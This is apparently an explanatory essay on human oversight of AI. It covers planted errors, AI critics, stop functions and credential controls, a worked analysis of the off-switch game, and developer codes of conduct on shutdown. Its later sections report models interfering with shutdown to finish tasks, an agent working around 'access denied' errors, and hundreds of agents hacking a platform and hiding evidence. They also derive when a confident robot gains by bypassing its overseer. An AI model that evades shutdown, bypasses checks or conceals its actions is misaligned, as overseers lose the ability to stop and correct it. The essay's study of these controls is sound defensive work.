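For a radiologist, judging first takes little extra time, since they have to read the scan anyway. It makes less sense for an agent's work, because a user checking a program would have to write one themselves first. A pause is easier to add. Mitchell and colleagues suggest stopping the agent before a consequential step and asking the user a question, such as what evidence would change their mind. But a pause helps only if the person uses it to think. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews visual search research which found that delaying people's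 responses did not stop them from missing rare targets.

People overseeing an AI can also leave the judging to another AI. McClune cites a news report that several contractors OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

### Planted errors

The rarer a target is, the more often people miss it, which is a serious problem for anyone overseeing a system that is nearly always right. Airports have long partly remedied this with software that projects pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the threat was fictional. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures their performance. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below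 a standard must take remedial training.

Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, one in ten of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either half or all of which contained a T, helped the students find the real Ts without significantly increasing false alarms. The students also searched about 8% longer before deciding that no T was there.

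When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A hospital that planted only large bleeds might therefore leave its radiologists as likely to miss thin ones as before. Planting also adds work, since one display in six was artificial. And finding letters is much simpler than reading scans, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own staff.

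Detecting a serious lapse takes far fewer planted errors than measuring performance precisely. If a radiologist catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 36% to 81%. The hospital also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before it can affect a patient's treatment.

### Rotation and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shorter shifts, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. The case for the first three, which address tiredness, is strong but indirect. In Anthropic's experiment, people blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 permission requests than early on, but nobody tested whether a break or a change of task would have restored their attention.

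Work without AI is meant to preserve skill. The colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on whether skill fades, so a hospital has reason to measure its radiologists' skill before spending much on retraining. It could have each radiologist read one list of scans a month without the tool, which would provide practice and show whether they still find the bleeds the tool tends to miss.

The fact-checkers became clearly more accurate with practice. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of raters, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of the rise could reflect which raters came back, but the rise was larger than the effect of most of the interface changes the researchers tried.

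### Logs that people can review

Reviewing logs is the main tool of systemic oversight. It happens after the event, so it cannot prevent harm to the first patient, but it does not depend on anyone staying alert overnight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest re-examining a sample of past approvals and comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions.

To be useful, a log has to record what the system produced, what the person saw, what they decided and how long they took. It also has to include the correct answer once it is known, because the safety officer can count missed bleeds only if somebody records the final diagnosis. The case for log review rests more on calculations like the one about the 20 missed bleeds than on trials. It is weakest for rare disasters, because there may be nothing to count until it is too late to prevent harm.

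### AI critics

A reviewer cannot check 50,000 lines of code or a long scientific paper alone in an afternoon. An AI critic can read all of it and point out possible faults for the reviewer to judge. But the reviewer may then defer to the critic as they would have deferred to the original system.

What an AI checker shows human raters greatly affects their accuracy. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of a checker's output on the sentences it was unsure about. Raters who saw its search results and quotations from sources were more accurate than unaided raters when the checker's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments,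 as in a debate, did not help.

When several raters who could see the quotations voted on each uncertain sentence, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice probably explains part of this gain, because more experienced raters later reached 90.3% without help. By then the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the checker's verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An organisation therefore needs to retest its critic as its staff and models improve.

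Scientific peer review shows how strong AI critics have become and what human overseers still need to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from the *Nature* family of journals. The AI reviewers had a larger share of comments that were correct, significant and well supported than the top-rated human reviewer did. They checked cross-references and code thoroughly and found valid problems that people had missed. But they exaggerated minor issues, lost track of material in long papers and misunderstood the conventions of specialised fields.

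The scientists spent 469 hours judging the comments, or about nine and a half minutes per comment. At that rate, a user would need more than six hours to judge 40 objections from a critic. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from producing criticism to deciding which criticism is justified. In one of its examples, a reviewer alleges that test data leaked into a model's training, although the paper under review documents that the test and training data were separate.

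Using several critics can help, but how much is unclear. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, some made by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, so combining them found more. However, the test did not count false alarms, so it cannot show whether the extra catches were worth the extra reading. The study of *Nature* papers found that AI reviewers' comments overlapped far more than those of human reviewers. The two findings are compatible, since models may notice different subtle errors and still share most of their opinions about a paper. The overlap is a good reason to keep a human reviewer on the panel.

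### How to measure whether oversight works

Effective oversight has to reduce harm, so the basic measurement compares results with and without the overseer. What to measure depends on the aim.

| Aim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Handover | How quickly the person takes control, and how well they handle the cases they take over |
| Error detection | The share of errors caught, the share of right outputs wrongly rejected, and whether somebody then fixes the problem |
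| Synergy | Total harm, compared with the system alone and the person alone |

The most convincing test is a trial like the Swedish one, which assigns cases to different arrangements at random and later establishes the right answers. It needs many cases. The welfare office would need about 4,700 claims under each arrangement to have a good chance of telling 29 errors per 1,000 from 40, and officials would have to decide every claim again to establish the right answers. Testing with planted errors takes less work, but the errors must resemble real ones, and the test must include enough correct outputs to reveal false alarms.

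Some warning signs of failing oversight take little effort to track. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether people spend no longer on complicated outputs than on simple ones, disagree with the system less often as a shift goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these proves that oversight has failed, since people may disagree less because the system has improved. Managers could also use the data to monitor workers, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the window open and do something else. The signs are useful for deciding when to run a proper test.

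The organisation should test people under their normal working conditions and set the pass mark before it sees the results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

### When no arrangement passes

Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen when meaningful oversight is not achievable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* proposes what it calls justified delegation, which means widening what a system may do only where there is evidence that people can limit it, detect its failures, recover from them and stay in control. An organisation without such evidence should therefore narrow the system's use.

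If the welfare office finds that its reviewers cannot recognise wrongful refusals, however it selects cases for review, it could let the system approve claims but leave every refusal to an official, because a wrong refusal can leave a family without income, whereas a wrong approval costs public money. Similarly, if the hospital's radiologists fail the test for some patients, it could have the radiologists read those patients' scans without the tool.

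A system can sometimes still be used when one kind of oversight fails. If reviewers add more errors than they remove, the best arrangement may be to have no case-by-case review, provided that audits reveal faults quickly, the office can reverse wrong decisions, and claimants can appeal to an official. This doesn't work where harm is immediate and permanent, because a later audit cannot undo it.

A system should be compared with what would happen without it, since people make mistakes too. Rejecting the Swedish screening software because it misses about one cancer in five would have meant keeping a routine that missed about one in four. But an organisation should not deploy a system if even a narrow use of it does more harm than current practice, or more than the organisation can justify to the people affected. The organisation should have to produce the evidence for this comparison, because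 a patient or claimant has no way to run the test.

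## Can a person stop or correct a system in mid-task?

Narrowing a system's use does not help once an agent has started to go wrong. Suppose the hospital's agent is reordering the scan queue. It has moved eight patients, booked two follow-up scans and assigned a second agent to find a surgeon when a radiologist notices that it has confused two patients with the same surname. The radiologist presses "stop". If the button only ends the model's current reply, the second agent keeps calling surgeons, the two bookings remain, and a patient whom the agent had removed from the queue but not yet put back is still missing from it.

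EU law will require high-risk systems to have a stop function. This takes more than a button, and most of what makes it work has to be in place before the agent starts.

### What has to be ready before anyone presses "stop"

Limits on an agent's speed and permissions restrict what it can do before somebody notices a fault. If the agent takes one action a second and the radiologist needs two minutes to see that something is wrong, the agent will have taken 120 actions. A limit of five actions a minute cuts that to ten. If the agent has no permission to edit patient files, it cannot damage them, however long the radiologist takes to notice a fault.

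*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* explains that when an agent calls a service through a structured interface, the request names the operation and its details, so the service can check who is asking, refuse a forbidden request and keep a record. Permissions are harder to enforce on an agent that works with a mouse and a screen, because one click may open a file and another may delete it.

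People stop reading approval requests when there are too many, so the hospital should save them for steps that nobody can reverse.

| What the agent does | What a person can do afterwards | A sensible control |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a scan in the queue | Move it back | Log the change |
| Books a follow-up scan | Cancel it before the patient travels | Hold the booking until morning |
| Pages a surgeon | Send a correction, but not recover the lost time | Check the number automatically |
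| Sends a patient's file to an outside address | Very little | Require approval, or give no permission |

A delay can make an action reversible, as when an email program holds each message for a minute before sending it. A delay like this works for a booking but not for an urgent alert.

Undoing an agent's work is hard when other people have changed the same queue since the agent started. The simplest method is to save a copy of the queue, called a checkpoint, and restore it later. But if the agent started at 02:00 and a doctor moved an urgent patient to the front at 02:20, restoring the 02:00 copy also undoes the doctor's change. It is safer to record the old and new value of every change the agent makes and reverse only those changes, starting with the latest. A person still has to resolve cases where a colleague has already acted on one of the agent's changes.

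Stopping the agent also means withdrawing its access. An agent should not hold passwords; a separate program, a credential broker, can keep them and issue a short-lived pass for each service. When the radiologist presses "stop", the broker issues no more passes to the agent or to any helper it has started. If each pass lasts five minutes and the services do not check whether it is still valid, the agent could continue for up to five minutes. An agent that has copied a permanent password into a script could continue for much longer.

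The system also needs a safe state to stop in. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, should pull over before it shuts down. For the hospital, the safe state is the ordinary queue, with a list of what the agent had finished and a named person who takes over the call to the surgeon. Database engineers group changes into transactions, so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent's software treats "remove the patient" and "insert the patient" as one transaction, stopping the agent can't leave the patient out of the queue.

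A person often wants to correct the agent and let it continue. The radiologist could pause it and add an instruction to match patients by date of birth as well as surname. This only adds text to the model's input, so the model may misapply the instruction or lose track of it in a long task. Withdrawing a permission works regardless of how the model interprets it, so it is the better choice when a repeated error would be dangerous.

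There is little evidence that such arrangements work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that researchers and companies have documented agents' growing range of abilities better than how agents recover from failure, which they often test only in settings they can reset. A hospital can collect its own evidence by running the agent in a copy of the hospital's systems and stopping it at 50 random points, each time recording when the last action occurred and checking every patient's place in the queue. By the rule of three, 50 stops without a failure would support a failure rate below about 6%.

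### Why a system might resist being stopped

All of these controls are weaker if the agent works against them. It could do so without an instinct for survival, because avoiding shutdown can be a useful step towards almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. GPT-6 Astra's workarounds for "access denied" errors show how an agent can treat a control as one more obstacle to the task, although they were not resistance to shutdown.

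In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a system a reason not to disable its off switch. In their game, a robot has a plan whose value to a person is *u*, which is positive if the plan helps and negative if it does harm. The robot tries to maximise *u* without knowing its exact value. It can carry out the plan at once, which includes disabling the switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by showing the person the plan and letting them allow it or press the switch.

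Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person always allows good plans and stops bad ones.

| The robot's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

With a perfect judge, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. The judge stops the plan when *u* is negative, which gives 0, and lets it proceed when *u* is positive, so the average value of deferring is E[max(*u*, 0)]. Since max(*u*, 0) is always at least as large as both *u* and 0, its average is at least as large as both E[*u*] and 0. It is strictly larger than both if the plan could turn out to be either good or bad.

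Deferring is useful because the person's decision carries information about the plan. If lightning cut the power half the time, regardless of the plan's value, deferring to it would be worth −1 in this example, less than switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot never gains from leaving the switch alone if it treats the person's decision as random in this way.

The benefit of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose its estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with an average of 5, so that acting without asking is worth 5. Deferring to a perfect judge is worth about 7 if the standard deviation is 10, but only 5.004 if it is 2. The game doesn't count the person's time, but if asking reduced the payoff by even 0.01, the more certain robot would do better to act without asking.

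### When the judge makes mistakes

Real overseers miss errors and stop good plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

Now suppose the robot gives the plan a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20, and the judge is wrong 20% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad.

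- Acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5.
- Deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4.

The robot now does better by bypassing the judge. In general, if *p* is the probability that the plan is good, *G* the gain from a good plan and *L* the loss from a bad one, and the judge stops a share *c* of bad plans and a share *w* of good ones, deferring beats acting when

*c* × (1 − *p*) × *L* > *w* × *p* × *G*.

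This is the earlier test of whether human review reduces errors, with the stakes added. The table applies it to gains of 10 and losses of 20. In the first row, acting loses value on average, so the judge's decisions must also produce a better average result than switching the system off.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Deferring pays if the judge errs less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 43% of the time |
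| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose estimate follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

*σ*² × *k* − |*μ*| × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and *k* measures how sharply the person's approval rises with the plan's value. For the robot with a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 10 and a perfect judge, this is about 3.5 − 1.5 = 2. If the person presses the switch at random, *k* is zero and deferring only costs value. If the robot is nearly certain, *σ*² is close to zero and even a fairly good judge may not be worth consulting.

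### Does deference fade as systems improve?

If a system defers only because it is uncertain, it will defer less as it grows more confident, whether or not the confidence is justified. Suppose the robot in the game reports 95% confidence that its plans are good, when only 60% are. It bypasses the judge and earns −2 per plan on average, when deferring to the same imperfect judge would have earned 3.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. Overconfidence is common in language models, as the SimpleQA tests with stated penalties showed.

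One reply is that a robot should defer less when its confidence is accurate, just as the car should not obey the toddler. But the person usually can't tell whether the confidence is accurate. In this example, always deferring to the judge loses 1.1 points per plan if the robot's 95% confidence is accurate and gains 5.2 if it isn't, so the rule is worth having if the chance that the confidence is inaccurate is more than about 17%. A robot that took this possibility into account would have reported less than 95% confidence.

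This suggests building systems that represent their own uncertainty accurately. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person who communicates a preference, which the robot uses to estimate what the person values. It proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it advises against building AI on machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the robot at 95% is uncertain and still bypasses the judge. The paper leaves open whether designers could give a robot starting assumptions that favour deferring.

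Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An agent with access to files, email and the web can choose from a very large number of actions.

Improving the judge may be more practical. If the judge errs 5% of the time instead of 20%, deferring is worth about 9.0 to the 95% robot, once again more than acting. Measures that help overseers catch errors therefore also give such a system more reason to accept their decisions.

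Another criticism is that the game leaves out too much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines the plan's value and the person knows that value, while the robot knows only the odds. But an overseer who checks on an agent after five hours of work may know less about the plan than the agent does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out the plan's value and then decide for itself.

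Today's language models also don't calculate these averages before they act. The game describes what a goal-directed system would have reason to do, and a developer can train a model to accept correction without relying on that reason. Soares and colleagues (2015) had earlier tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch by adjusting its goals. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent with no preference between disabling the switch and switching itself off, which would be of little use to a hospital.

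### How developers write the rule

Developers now put the requirement in documents that describe how their models should behave. Microsoft released a draft for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to count any breach of the code as a failure. Under the last rule, a model that finishes its task by evading a stop has failed, which addresses the coffee problem.

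In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including a decision to pause or stop it. Claude may disagree openly or decline to help with something it finds wrong, but it may not resist through deception or sabotage. This commitment is also meant not to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. That directly addresses the weakness in the off-switch game, because the commitment is supposed to hold even when Claude is 99.9% confident in its judgement.

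OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its "formal framework for model behavior". The versions from late 2025 bar a model from making self-preservation or evading shutdown a goal of its own.

| Document | What it asks about correction and shutdown |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's draft code | Never resist either |
| Anthropic's constitution | Object openly if necessary, but do not undermine oversight |
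| OpenAI's Model Spec | Do not pursue self-preservation or evade shutdown |

Microsoft's wording is the easiest to test, because a tester can simply press "stop" and check the result. Anthropic's wording requires judging which objections are legitimate, but it also covers orders that a model should refuse. A system can accept a stop without obeying every instruction. If the hospital's agent stops for anyone who asks, a prankster could interrupt it, but if it has a safe state to stop in, this should do far less harm than editing records for anyone who asks.

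The companies also disagree about whether a model could have interests of its own. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, while Microsoft says its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare. A company that is uncertain about this has an extra reason to explain why it asks a model to accept shutdown.

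A written rule affects a model only if training instills it. Microsoft planned six weeks of public comment before using its code of conduct in training, and *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the 37-page draft as a guide for models from 2027 onwards. In published shutdown tests, models usually comply, but some have interfered with a shutdown to finish a task, and the wording of the instructions makes a large difference.

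### Treating the model as an insider who may err

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should not rely on a model's good behaviour or its developer's assurances. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that he wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, like employees with access to important systems. A model can be a risk without being malicious, because it may make mistakes or an attacker may take control of it. Engineers also cannot trace its behaviour to a particular line of code, as they can with ordinary software.

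Companies already limit what powerful employees can access, log what they do and contain the damage they could cause. Nadella wants the same controls for AI models, kept outside the model, with an "emergency brake" that lets an authorised person pause or shut it down mid-task. He says no model should check its own work, and every important action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter. He also asks companies to test whole systems continuously and to quickly tell the people affected when one fails.

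This approach addresses the off-switch problem differently, because the agent loses access when the credential broker stops issuing passes, whether or not it would have agreed to. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells Agent 365, a product for controlling agents. Technology Record's *Issue 40* (2026) describes the product as handling agents' registration, access and security. The argument is still sound, and a hospital can apply it with any vendor's tools.

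External controls still work better when the model cooperates, since a capable model that resists them might find a gap. The risks tracked in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) include loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model.

The comparison with an employee also fails when agents work in large numbers. BNN Bloomberg reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and at times tried to hide the evidence. Nobody could stop that many agents one by one, and withdrawing credentials they share would halt them all only on systems that accept those credentials. If agents have stolen access to another organisation's computers, the company running the agents cannot revoke that access and has to shut down the machines the agents run on.
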